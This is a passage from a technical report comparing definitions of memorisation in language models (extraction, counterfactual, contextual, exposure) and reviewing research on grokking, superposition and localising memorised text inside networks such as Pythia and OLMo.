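In this language, a string is frequent because its rules are probable, so frequent strings are also more predictable. The reversed order may not carry over to text that is frequent because people copied it. The Gretzky quotation, for example, is frequent only because thousands of people repeated it, so a model that had seen no copy would predict it badly. The reversal is not universal even among formal languages, since in a second one, two of the three strings started to count as counterfactually memorised at the same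 epoch.

### Entropy, dataset size and natural language

Ghosh and colleagues also measured how many training strings count as memorised at the epoch when the model predicts unseen strings best. Nearly all strings in the high-entropy language counted as memorised by the contextual and counterfactual measures, as did a sizeable share in the low-entropy language. With the 0.2 threshold, none counted as memorised in the high-entropy language, but almost all did in the low-entropy one.

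The grammar again explains the threshold's result. A perfect model of the high-entropy language would have an average loss of 0.35 nats per token, because half a bit per token is unpredictable, compared with 0.10 nats for the low-entropy language. A threshold of 0.2 lies between the two, so a model can get below it in the low-entropy language by learning the grammar alone, but in the high-entropy language it would have to store much of a typical string to do so.

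From these experiments, Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a model cannot learn a language optimally without memorising some of its training strings. They fine-tuned on at most 1,024 strings for 50 epochs, far from a single pass over trillions of tokens. Their count also includes any string with a score above zero, however small the gain. But memorisation was still present at the best epoch when they averaged the scores, which accounts for the size of the gain.

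The measures also moved in opposite directions as the training set grew from 16 strings to 1,024. The models got better at predicting unseen strings, and more training strings fell below the loss threshold and so counted as memorised. Contextual and counterfactual memorisation decreased, because a model that has learned the language better can predict a string better without having trained on it. The loss threshold also showed far more memorisation among the most frequent tenth of strings than among the least frequent tenth, while the other two measures showed almost no difference.

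For these larger comparisons, Ghosh and colleagues estimated L_out from unseen strings of similar frequency instead of retraining a model without each string. They first checked this method against actual retraining on three models and three languages, and found small errors that shrank with more data. The method would be less reliable on natural text, because two equally common passages can differ greatly in how predictable they are.

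The researchers checked the basic disagreement on Shakespeare, English web pages, and German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali text. In each dataset they followed one string that was easy for the model before fine-tuning, one that was moderately hard and one that was hard. The measures gave different starting points for memorisation, and the lowest L_out differed between strings. These results support using a separate baseline for each text. The researchers chose the strings by difficulty, so the checks do not test the effect of frequency.

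A contextually memorised string can still help a model generalise. When Ghosh and colleagues added a string to the training data, the model's loss fell on that string and on unseen strings with a similar structure. The loss fell less on strings with a less similar structure, and occasionally rose slightly.

The choice of measure also matters when someone uses it to control training. Ghosh and colleagues temporarily left out strings that the model had already learned. Selecting strings by low training loss mainly removed frequent ones, while selecting those whose loss had dropped below an estimate of min L_out removed strings of all frequencies. Both methods reduced contextual memorisation, but only the second kept the loss on unseen strings from rising again in every frequency group.

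### Verdicts on the six test cases

The two tables below apply the main definitions to the six test cases from the start of the report. A dagger (†) marks a verdict inferred from the definition. The other verdicts rest on measurements of the text itself or of a similar one. For the random number, we assume that the model ranks it first among all alternatives, as in the nine-digit example.

The definitions in this table test one finished model.

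| Text | Extraction | Matched comparison | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from 1 to 1000 | Yes: the model continues the pattern | Yes† with prose as controls, no† with other lists | Not valid†: the right order would rank first anyway |
| Famous quotation | Yes: a suitable prompt produces it | Yes†: similar unseen sentences score lower | Not valid†: nobody drew the wording at random |
| Template page | Yes: the prefix reveals the pattern | No† with unseen pages from the same template | For the name only†, if somebody drew it at random |
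| Random number planted once | Not always: greedy decoding can miss it | Yes†: other random numbers score lower | Yes: the maximum, about 30 bits |
| Report of a single event | Usually no†: one appearance is rarely enough | Uncertain†: it may score no higher than unseen reports | Not valid†: nobody drew the wording at random |
| Sentence never in the training data | Yes with an optimised prompt | Almost always no†: it is like the controls | Not valid†: nobody drew the wording at random |

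The next table covers definitions that need other models for comparison.

| Text | Counterfactual (one document left out) | Contextual (every copy left out) | Unintended memorisation in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from 1 to 1000 | No†: other lists teach counting | No†: other lists teach counting | No†: the reference model can count |
| Famous quotation | No†: thousands of copies remain | Yes†: no other text supplies the wording | No†: a reference model trained on the web knows it |
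| Template page | No: similar pages score 0.02 to 0.04 | No†: similar pages supply most of it | For the name only† |
| Random number planted once | Yes†: no other text helps | Yes†: no other text helps | Yes†: up to about 30 bits |
| Report of a single event | Yes: 0.28 for the school report | Probably†, with a lower score | Yes†: for names and quotations |
| Sentence never in the training data | Not defined: there is nothing to leave out | Not defined: there is nothing to leave out | No†, unless the reference model is too weak |

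The definitions agree most on the random number and are most evenly split on the quotation. The counterfactual and contextual columns differ on the quotation because of what the researcher leaves out of the training data, not because of the formulas. If Zhang and colleagues left out every document containing the quotation, their counterfactual score would be high too.

### Where the disagreements come from

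Much of the disagreement, both in general and over the quotation, comes from different baselines. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* uses the probability of the same words after unrelated prefixes as its baseline. The quotation would very probably count as memorised by this standard, since its second half rarely follows random text.

Even with the same baseline, definitions can disagree about whether a sequence is memorised because they use different cutoffs. The prior-aware paper treats a sequence as counterfactually memorised only if the difference between IN and OUT models is large, while Ghosh and colleagues count any positive difference. In the RealNews experiment, raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce the share of documents counted as memorised at some point in training from 99.5% to 15%.

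Definitions also differ in the unit of text they score. A model can reproduce one striking paragraph of an article even if the article's counterfactual score, averaged over the whole document, is low. The counterfactual score also depends on whether a document's near-duplicates are left out of training along with it. In the RealNews calculation above, leaving them all out would give a score of 0.60 however many there were. The negative correlation with repetition would then probably disappear, and might reverse.

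The definitions can also disagree because counterfactual memorisation averages over training runs, while an extraction test examines one model. Suppose 10 of 100 IN models learn a document perfectly, while the other 90 predict 40% of its tokens correctly, the same as the OUT models. The document's counterfactual memorisation score is 0.06, barely above that of a template page, but an extraction test on one of the ten would reproduce the document in full.

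### Which disagreements are real conflicts

Extraction and counterfactual memorisation can give different results on repeated text, but these results mostly don't conflict because they measure different things. Suppose somebody asks a developer to delete a web page and retrain the model. Extraction shows whether the current model reveals the page's contents, and the counterfactual score estimates how much deleting that one page would help. If the page is extractable but has a low score, other copies are probably supplying the same text, and the developer needs to delete those too. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two kinds of memorisation are not opposites, since a suitable prompt may well extract a rare document with a high counterfactual score.

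Cooper and colleagues found that the model had memorised much more of *The Da Vinci Code* than users could realistically extract, but this gap is not a conflict either. There is also no conflict when a text fails a matched comparison but has a high counterfactual score, because failing the comparison is not evidence that the model did not memorise the text.

The disagreement over the loss threshold is a real conflict if researchers use the threshold to decide when a model has memorised a string instead of learning the language, because contextual memorisation is meant to answer the same question. The evidence here favours contextual memorisation, because in the low-entropy language a model that had stored nothing would pass the threshold on most strings. Extraction tests have the same problem when researchers treat success as proof of storage, as the counting case shows.

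The quotation is a harder case because both definitions use a reasonable baseline. A test that leaves every copy out of the training data classes the quotation as memorised, while a measure in bits with a web-trained reference model gives it a score near zero. Both are meant to separate memorisation from general knowledge, but they differ on whether the exact words of a famous sentence count as general knowledge. More training runs would not settle that, because it is a choice about what to count. Either choice may be defensible for a lawyer or a privacy officer, but the score near zero is misleading for a researcher who wants to know whether a network contains the words, because it shows only that the reference model has learned them too.

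## From a memorised text to a memorised mechanism

Once a researcher knows that a model has memorised a text, the next question is often where in the network the text is stored. Finding the parts of a network that a behaviour depends on is known as localisation. The usual method is ablation, which means disabling a part of the network to see what stops working. Suppose that disabling a component C, say a group of 40 neurons, stops a model from reciting a text x and leaves other text alone. Many people would conclude that C stores x. The argument has three premises:

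1. The model has memorised x.
2. Disabling C stops the model from producing x.
3. Disabling C does little harm to comparable text that the model has not memorised.

The conclusion is that C holds memorised content and not an abstraction, meaning a rule or pattern that also applies to other texts.

If memorisation is defined as extraction, all three premises can be true and the conclusion false. Let x be a list of consecutive integers from a training page, and let C be the part of the network that counts. The model reproduces the list, so x counts as memorised. Disabling C stops the model from reproducing x but doesn't harm its performance on the news articles used as controls, because they require no counting. Following the argument, we would then classify a counting mechanism as a stored list.

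### What each premise needs

The counting example shows why extraction is weak evidence for the first premise. A counterfactual score corrects for predictability, but it is an average over many trained networks, and the network that contains C may not have learned x. For ordinary prose, the best evidence comes from comparing the studied network with OUT models trained without near-copies of x. For a canary, high exposure in the studied network is enough. Even then, the premise establishes only that the network learned something from x. In the knitting example, C might be the part that learned the notation.

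The second premise is a causal claim about one network, and none of the definitions covers it. The result of testing it still depends on how a researcher measures "producing x". Under greedy decoding, lowering the probability of one token from 0.6 to 0.4 can end a recitation, even if the other 49 tokens are as probable as before. The change in each token's log-probability better indicates how much of the text depends on C. A component can also be necessary without storing any of the text. For example, some parts of a network process the prefix, and without them the model may not identify which text to continue.

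The third premise depends on the choice of controls. They should require the same abilities as x, and the model should predict them about as well as x before the ablation. If the model already predicts the controls badly, disabling C can do little further damage. Suitable controls are hard to find for a long recited passage, since a model rarely predicts unseen prose as well as text it can recite.

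### A network with a known mechanism

Researchers can check the argument on a network small enough to understand. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on modular addition. Each network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830 sums. Accuracy on these quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the unseen sums stayed low for around 10,000 epochs before rising to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

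The finished network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face with 113 hours, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on five circles at once, each with a different spacing between successive numbers. Nanda and colleagues call the five spacings key frequencies. For inputs a and b, the network's score for a possible answer c is approximately

score(c) = sum over the key frequencies k of αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

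where αₖ is the weight on frequency k. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines differ and partly cancel.

This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing all but the key frequencies from the scores lowered the loss by 70%. Removing instead the directions in the network's internal activity that carry the key frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing at random.

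Nanda and colleagues also applied two ablations throughout training. Excluded loss is the loss on training sums after removing the key frequencies. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the key frequencies. These measures divide training into phases, and the table adds the memorisation scores for each phase.

| Phase | Training sums correct | Unseen sums correct | Average IN minus OUT accuracy | How the network gets training sums right |
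|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400 | near 100% by the end | low | near 1 | Stored answers |
| Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400 | near 100% | low | near 1 | Increasingly by the general algorithm |
| After cleanup, from epoch 14,000 | near 100% | near 100% | near 0 | The general algorithm |

Nanda and colleagues did not train IN and OUT models, so the fourth column uses the gap between training and test accuracy as an estimate of the score. A network that only stored answers would get an unseen sum right about once in 113 attempts, so its score would be about 0.99.

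The network reproduces the training answers equally well in every phase, so an extraction-style test cannot distinguish stored answers from calculated ones. The counterfactual score separates the first phase from the last but is misleading in the middle one. At about epoch 9,000, a training sum still scores near 1. Removing the key frequencies then raises the loss on training sums, as the second premise requires, but it can hardly reduce accuracy on unseen sums, because the network already gets most of them wrong. Someone who accepted these results as controls would conclude that the key frequencies hold memorised answers, when they actually implement the general algorithm.

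Restricted loss shows the mistake, because it starts to fall before the full network's loss on unseen sums does. The key frequencies are therefore already useful for new sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies whether different networks learn the same mechanism, explains that "noise" from the memorised answers interferes with the general algorithm until weight decay removes those answers.

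Nanda and colleagues identified which frequencies to keep from the finished network, so a researcher at epoch 9,000 would not know them. They expected the memorised answers to be spread across frequencies. In this network, then, the general mechanism is compact and is the easiest component to isolate.

### Two circuits for the same answer

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) suggest why the general algorithm replaces the stored answers. They use "circuit" for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores for the possible answers. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large scores with smaller parameters. Weight decay penalises large parameters, so it favours the more efficient circuit.

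A memorising circuit needs larger parameters as the training set grows because it has to store each new sum, whereas a general circuit already handles the new sums. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size above which generalising becomes more efficient than memorising. They tested this on networks with only one kind of circuit. They trained the memorising networks on random answers and the general ones on large datasets, and checked that over 95% of the general networks' output came from the trigonometric algorithm. As predicted, the parameter size needed for a given score grew with the dataset only in the memorising networks.

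Varma and colleagues also took networks that had learned to add and continued training them on a small subset of the sums. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell to near zero, a reversal they call ungrokking. They do not discuss what this implies for counterfactual scores, which researchers usually estimate from models trained on subsets of the data. A random quarter of the training set that Nanda and colleagues used would contain about 960 sums, which is probably near or below the critical size. Models trained on such quarters might never learn to add, and every sum would then score near 1, even though a network trained on the full set calculates the answers.

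Near the critical size, one network can contain both circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, and at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen sums. One of their examples reached 83%. The average counterfactual score at that accuracy would be about 1 − 0.83 = 0.17, but this does not mean that stored answers make up 17% of the mechanism. Both circuits favour the right answer on a training sum, but they usually favour different answers on an unseen sum, and the network then gives the stronger circuit's answer. A small change in their relative strength can therefore greatly change accuracy on unseen sums.

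Ablation is also harder to interpret in such a network. If either circuit alone can give the right answer to a training sum, disabling the memorising circuit doesn't change the network's answer. The second premise then fails, even though the network has stored the answer.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. They also point out that it assumes there are no circuits between the memorising and the general ones. They expect a language model to have many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies, so a sharp division between the two kinds may be specific to tasks like modular addition.

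### Neither size nor timing identifies the mechanism

A researcher cannot reliably infer the mechanism from the size of the model or the stage of training. Song and Ye tested how size affects grokking by training small transformers of many widths on modular division. For each width, they measured how long the model took to generalise and how long an identical model took to memorise random answers with the same information content. The small models that generalised immediately had enough capacity to memorise, but they could generalise faster than they could memorise. Larger models memorised faster and showed grokking.

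The size at which every run grokked was typically about 32% below the size at which the two times were equal, so the comparison predicts the trend better than the exact point. Song and Ye also predicted that no model size would grok consistently for moduli above about 168. They found five exceptions, at moduli 173, 181 and 191, but none of the sizes they tested grokked in all ten runs at 193, 197 or 199.

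The phases can also occur in the reverse order, with generalisation first and memorisation afterwards. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial language with two million equally likely grammatical strings. A model that had learned the grammar perfectly but stored no strings would need log₂(2,000,000), or 20.93, bits to encode each string. Early in training, the number of bits needed fell towards this value for both training and unseen strings. Later, in the two larger of the three models, it fell below this value for training strings and rose above it for unseen strings.

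Their training set contained one million strings, half of all the grammatical ones. A model that stored the whole set perfectly would need log₂(1,000,000), or 19.93 bits per string, so memorisation could reduce the bits needed per training string by at most one on average. Yet the largest model came to need many more bits for unseen strings, so a very small score in bits can accompany a large change in how a network works.

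### Data points and features in a toy model

In modular addition, researchers know what the general mechanism looks like but have only a rough picture of the memorised one. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, built a model in which both mechanisms are visible. Its input is a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. The model has to compress the list into two numbers and then reconstruct it. Earlier work had shown that such models can represent more features than they have dimensions, a phenomenon called superposition.

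The model gave each training example its own direction in the two-dimensional space when there were few examples, so the examples formed the corners of a regular polygon. When there were many examples, it gave directions to five of the 10,000 features, which formed a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. Henighan and colleagues suggest, as a deliberately naive theory, that a model memorises when it treats single data points as features.

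They could not interpret the model at intermediate dataset sizes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported that this was largely a failure of optimisation. With better training, a memorising solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, but above about 1,000 it gradually shifted from storing single examples to storing clusters of similar ones. A cluster falls between an example and a feature in generality, as the frame of a template page falls between a single page and a rule of English.

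Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the main result, also trained the model on 30,000 examples with one of them repeated five times. The model learned four general features instead of five and gave the repeated example its own direction. The hidden layer has only two neurons, so disabling either would affect both the stored example and the general features. The third premise would therefore fail even though the network has stored the example. To separate the example from the general features, a researcher would have to find its direction and remove that instead of a neuron.

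A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that the paper's solution for small datasets should be called memorisation, arguing that when there are fewer examples than features, treating the examples as the features explains the data just as well and more simply. One of the paper's authors replied that only the solution based on the true features did better than chance on test data. That settles the question for this model because the researchers chose how to generate the data. For natural text, someone has to decide which new cases a general mechanism should handle.

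Another commenter recommended counterfactual memorisation as the working definition and suggested handling near-duplicates by leaving every document that contains a given string out of training. Leaving out every document about frogs would go further, but that test would measure generalisation. The commenter tentatively proposed calling it memorisation if removing the documents selected by a very simple rule destroys the model's performance on them, with some limit on how many documents the rule removes.

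The same idea could apply to Jermyn's model. Removing one of the five copies from the training data would probably leave the stored direction in place, while removing all five should eliminate it. Nobody in the discussion reports trying this, but it would connect a counterfactual score to a particular part of a network.

### Rules and facts in one predictor

Some tasks require a network to use a rule and store exceptions. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a simple version mathematically. Each training example is a list of random numbers with one of two labels. A hidden rule determines the labels of most examples. The remaining fraction ε, the "facts", have labels chosen at random with equal probability. The training data don't mark which examples are facts. The predictor's memorisation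 error is the share of facts it gets wrong, and its generalisation error is the share of new examples on which it disagrees with the rule.

A simple linear predictor cannot do well on both memorisation and generalisation, but more flexible predictors called kernel methods can. With ε at 0.1 and about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, a suitably chosen kernel method gets every fact right and has a generalisation error of 0.2084. The lowest generalisation error any method could achieve is 0.2008.

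These figures also give average counterfactual scores. The predictor fits every training label, so its IN accuracy is 1 for both kinds of example.

| Training example | IN accuracy | OUT accuracy | IN minus OUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact with a random label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| An example that follows the rule | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The examples that follow the rule have a positive score because the predictor has learned the rule imperfectly and fits the rest of their labels individually. With a cutoff of 0.1, both kinds of example would count as memorised. The score ranks them correctly, but a researcher looking for the component behind a "memorised" example could easily find the one that has learned the rule.

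Farné and colleagues ran a related experiment with photographs. The network had to learn a rule for telling cats from dogs and memorise random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars, out of 6,144 training images. They trained a four-layer image network, froze everything except its final layer, and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation, which limits the size of its weights. The version that did best on new cats and dogs still gave every car its assigned label. When they replaced the learned features with untrained random ones, the best version failed to reproduce a substantial share of the car labels.

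The final layer in this experiment is a single weighted sum that serves both purposes, so disabling it would destroy both. The result does not rule out separate components earlier in the network. Farné and colleagues leave open whether, in larger architectures, memorisation is confined to particular parts, such as those that process each position separately.

### What a stronger test would need

These experiments suggest a stronger version of the three-premise argument, one that also checks whether OUT models contain C and whether C works on new cases. None of the papers sets out this version as a whole, so it is an inference from their results.

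Looking for C in OUT models means looking for a component that does the same job, wherever it is. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starts used the same algorithm with different key frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changes in architecture and training settings produce different circuits for the same task. OUT models with no matching component may do the job another way, so the search should cover several OUT models. These models should be trained on nearly as much data as the original network, to avoid the problem with small subsets, and without any near-copies of x.

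The check on new cases requires inputs that follow the same supposed rule but share no wording with the training data. For counting, these could be ranges of integers absent from that data. The researcher should test C with competing mechanisms disabled, as restricted loss does, because stored answers can hide a general circuit that already works. For a news report, the new cases might be questions about the event in fresh wording. If C helps answer them, it holds facts from the report and not only its word order, though such facts are still far from a general rule.

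| Do OUT models have a component like C? | Does C work on new cases? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | C is a general mechanism learned from other texts, such as counting |
| No | Yes | C is a general mechanism learned from x, such as the knitting notation |
| Yes | No | C holds content that other texts also supply, or does routine processing that x requires |
| No | No | C holds content stored from x |

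Only the last row supports the original conclusion, and many real components will fall between the rows. Researchers could estimate how often the test goes wrong by first running it on networks whose mechanism they know. Networks trained on random answers would provide examples of memorisation, and fully trained modular-addition networks would provide examples of a rule.

At epoch 9,000 of training on modular addition, the key frequencies should fall in the first row. Omitting one of the 3,830 training sums would hardly stop a network from forming the general circuit, and the fall in restricted loss shows that the circuit is already becoming useful for new sums. For most large language models, nobody outside the developer can train suitable OUT models. The check on new cases is a more practical place to start because it needs only the network itself.

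## What studies of model internals have shown, and which definition they used

A modern language model is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, made up of heads, and a feed-forward part, made up of neurons. Several research groups have tried to find out which of these parts a model needs to reproduce memorised text. Most chose texts that the model could recite, but recitation is weak evidence that the model has memorised a text, which is the first premise of the three-premise argument.

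### Finding the parts that a recited text depends on

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small 12-layer model. They took 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens from its training data and prompted the model with the first half of each. Under greedy decoding it completed 442 of them exactly, and the researchers called these memorised. For comparison they used 12,422 paragraphs on which the model got no more than the first 10 tokens right.

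Stoehr and colleagues then looked for weights to adjust to make the memorised paragraphs less probable without changing the model's predictions on the others. Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. It attends mostly to the rarest tokens in the prefix, and they suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking it up. In one prefix, replacing the word "email" with a random token shortened the correct output by 45 tokens, even though it was about 20 tokens before the suffix.

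Adjusting only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients disrupted recitation at least as well as adjusting all the weights, and did less harm to the comparison paragraphs. Adjusting a random 0.1% did not work.

The experiment by Stoehr and colleagues shows that GPT-Neo relies on certain weights to recite boilerplate, but not that those weights store a particular paragraph. The memorised examples they print include a newsletter sign-up notice, a baseball trademark notice and the code for a web page's navigation bar. The most frequent of the 13,450 paragraphs occurs 40,382 times in the training data. In one example, the prompt ends partway through a sentence that appears in full earlier in the prompt, so the model can copy the rest. The comparison paragraphs were also in the training data, but the model predicted them badly. The two groups may therefore differ in how frequent and predictable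 they are, as well as in whether the model stored them.

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used better controls. They collected sequences that GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models could reproduce almost word for word, such as Bible verses, lines of Shakespeare and mailing addresses. For each sequence, they used a localisation method to select a small share of the feed-forward neurons, disabled those neurons, and measured the effect on that sequence, on the other memorised sequences and on random text. The other memorised sequences are useful controls because the model also predicts them accurately before any neurons are disabled.

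The table shows how far per-token accuracy on the suffix fell when the most effective of five methods picked 0.5% of the neurons.

| Model | Fall in accuracy on the target sequence | Fall in accuracy on other memorised sequences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 57.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Pythia 2.8B | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Pythia 6.9B | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |

Disabling the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by half a point at most, so the method had found neurons that matter to the target. But in GPT-2 XL, disabling the neurons for one address also lowered accuracy on other addresses, and there was similar spillover between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the method had picked some of the wrong neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. If the model does share neurons in this way, the neurons for one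 address may hold the general format of an address as well as that address's details.

*Guess or Recall?* (2025) raises a related doubt about texts chosen by extraction, because the models guessed a significant share of the extractable passages using general language ability. The researchers trained classifiers on the attention weights of Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. The grouping that best matched the weights separated these guessed passages from passages the models recall because they occur many times in the training data. Passages that the models could reproduce after seeing them only a few times had no attention mechanism of their own.

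### Planting text to know where it came from

Chang and colleagues also tested whether localisation methods can find a text whose location is known. They used 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, after the models' training data were collected. For each sentence, they picked a small random set of feed-forward weights and trained only those weights until the model had memorised the sentence. When the set contained 0.1% of the weights and the methods could name 0.5% of neurons, the best method found more than 80% of the corresponding neurons in three of four models.

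The model almost certainly learned the sentence from the added training, because the model before that training serves as a baseline. The result is good evidence that these methods can find compactly stored text, but it doesn't show that ordinary training stores text compactly, because the researchers chose where the model could store it.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, planted text without restricting where the model could store it. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on the same data, except that for one copy they inserted new passages from web pages published after Pythia's training data were collected. The other copy, the control, is in effect an OUT model that shares nearly all its training history with the model under study.

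In their main experiment on internals, Huang and colleagues examined about 2,000 tokens from 120 sequences memorised by Pythia 160M, some of which were passages with their tokens shuffled. The control model, which had not seen the sequences, predicted about a quarter of these tokens correctly, so the researchers excluded that quarter from the rest of the analysis. An extraction test on only the model that had seen the sequences would have counted those tokens as memorised.

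Huang and colleagues then copied internal activations from the model that had memorised the text into the control model, while both processed the same prefix. Copying activations at the last layer made the control model produce the next memorised token in 85% of cases. But copying from any single component almost never made it produce four memorised tokens in a row. They conclude that no single internal state holds the whole passage.

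Huang and colleagues also measured how much of a component's contribution depends on weights that changed when the model memorised the text. For each component, they compared three conditions: copying its output into the control, copying only its input so that the control's own weights compute the output, and copying neither. If the control produced the memorised token in 40%, 28% and 10% of cases respectively, its own weights would reproduce (28 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 60%, of the component's effect. The measured figure was above 50% for most components but only about 30% for a few in early layers, where the researchers think some of the memorised information is probably stored.

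The high figures show that most components need little new learning to contribute to recitation. The model could still have stored information specific to the passage. An early layer could supply that information, and later layers could turn it into words as they do for any other text.

Huang and colleagues also retested several ways of making a model forget, including the sparse adjustment of Stoehr and colleagues. After that adjustment, GPT-Neo 125M reproduced an average of 23 tokens of a 50-token suffix from the original prefix. The researchers then tried about a thousand variants of each prefix, starting or ending at different points or with a word replaced, and the longest match averaged 36 tokens. Taking the best of a thousand attempts should raise the average somewhat, but a model that had lost a passage would be unlikely to produce 36 consecutive tokens of it. The adjustment therefore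 seems to have blocked one way of reaching the text without removing it.

### Giving repeated texts their own neurons

In the experiment described under exposure, Ghosal and colleagues found that repeated natural stories were harder to remove from a trained model than random strings. They then changed the training procedure so that information about repeated texts would collect in neurons that could be removed later.

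Ghosal and colleagues first followed earlier work, letting repeated texts update only a reserved set of neurons and all other texts update only the remaining ones. The resulting model was worse at predicting new stories, and disabling the reserved neurons made it worse still. The researchers explain that the remaining neurons had learned to work alongside the reserved ones. Disabling a component can therefore harm predictions on other text even if the component learned only from the memorised texts, so such harm in an ablation does not prove that the component holds general knowledge.

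Their second design, called memorization sinks, lets every text update a shared set of neurons. In the small version, this set contains 70% of the feed-forward neurons. The rest form a pool. Each text always activates the same part of the pool, and that part is inactive for most other texts. Information about a repeated text can build up there without later training overwriting it. After training, the researchers remove the whole pool.

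The experiments used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text with some repeated children's stories. In ordinary training, the loss on repeated stories fell well below the loss on unseen ones. Removing the sinks closed at least half of this gap, and the models predicted unseen stories about as well as ordinary models did. The method requires records of which texts are copies of each other. In a small-scale test, it still worked when 10% of these records were wrong, but it isolated memorised text less well when half were wrong.

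In the small experiments, Ghosal and colleagues chose the repeated stories at random, so comparing them with unseen stories estimates the average effect of training on them repeatedly. This supports the first premise much better than an extraction test would. The results show that designers can make a model keep much of this information in removable neurons, but ordinary models may not do so.

### What else fails when recitation stops

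Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate recitation from other abilities without locating individual texts. They rewrote each weight matrix in the feed-forward layers as a sum of components and estimated each component's curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises when the component changes, averaged over about 20 million tokens.

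A component can have a large effect on a few texts and still have a low average effect. Suppose changing component A has an effect of 1 on every text, while changing component B has an effect of 100 on one text in 10,000 and none on the others. The average effect is 1 for A and 0.01 for B. Removing components with low average curvature should therefore harm abilities that few texts use and leave widely shared ones intact.

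The researchers edited OLMo 2 7B by removing low-curvature components from three of its 32 layers. To tune and test the edit, they chose about 1,000 passages from the model's training data. A passage counted as memorised if, after a 64-token prefix, the model's most probable token was correct at each of the next 48 positions. They discarded near-identical passages, then used half of the rest for tuning and half for testing. They also tested the edit on famous historical quotations, asking the model for the last eight tokens.

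Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on the test passages and to 16.1% on the quotations. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, rose from 19.0 to 22.8 on ordinary text (lower is better). Another method, which needs a list of passages to forget, left 60% of the quotations intact. The next table shows how much of its original performance the edited model kept on each kind of task.

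| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Exact recitation | 3% to 16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model set out every step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It also lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model, while its accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

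Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why arithmetic suffers. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise components that few other tasks use. A component that counts or adds could have low average curvature because it is rarely used, even though it follows a general rule. Low curvature therefore indicates narrow use, but not necessarily stored text. Choosing passages by extraction does not help to distinguish the two, since a model can recite a passage either because it has stored the text or because it uses a component of this kind.

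Part of the contrast in the table comes from how the tasks are scored. If an edited model still got each token right 93% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only about 3% of 48-token suffixes without error (0.93⁴⁸). In a separate test of the edited model, the output matched the true text for 6.6 tokens on average, which suggests a per-token accuracy nearer 87%. The edit does damage recitation, but measured per token, that damage might look more like the damage to factual recall.

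There is also some doubt about how much curvature contributes to the result. A cruder edit ignored curvature and removed the components that contributed least to the weight matrices. In the same 7B model, it reduced recitation to 3.0% on the test passages and 17.5% on the quotations, with slightly lower perplexity. The curvature method had a clearer advantage in the 1B model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations, compared with 39.6% after the cruder edit.

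In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) looked for the parts of a passage where memorisation matters most. They compared each token's log-probability under the model being studied with its log-probability under a reference model that had seen the passage less. The difference is large where only the model being studied has learned a detail, as with the address in the sentence about the clinic.

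Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive difference. Zhang, Shang and Li checked this signal by comparing models trained with and without particular sequences. Scores from a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models were very good at identifying which tokens a 6.9-billion-parameter model predicted better because their sequence was in its training data, while the larger model's own confidence was no better than guessing. The signal that guided their method therefore had counterfactual evidence behind it, although they judged the method's success by extraction. They acknowledge that a high score at a single position can still reflect legitimate learning.

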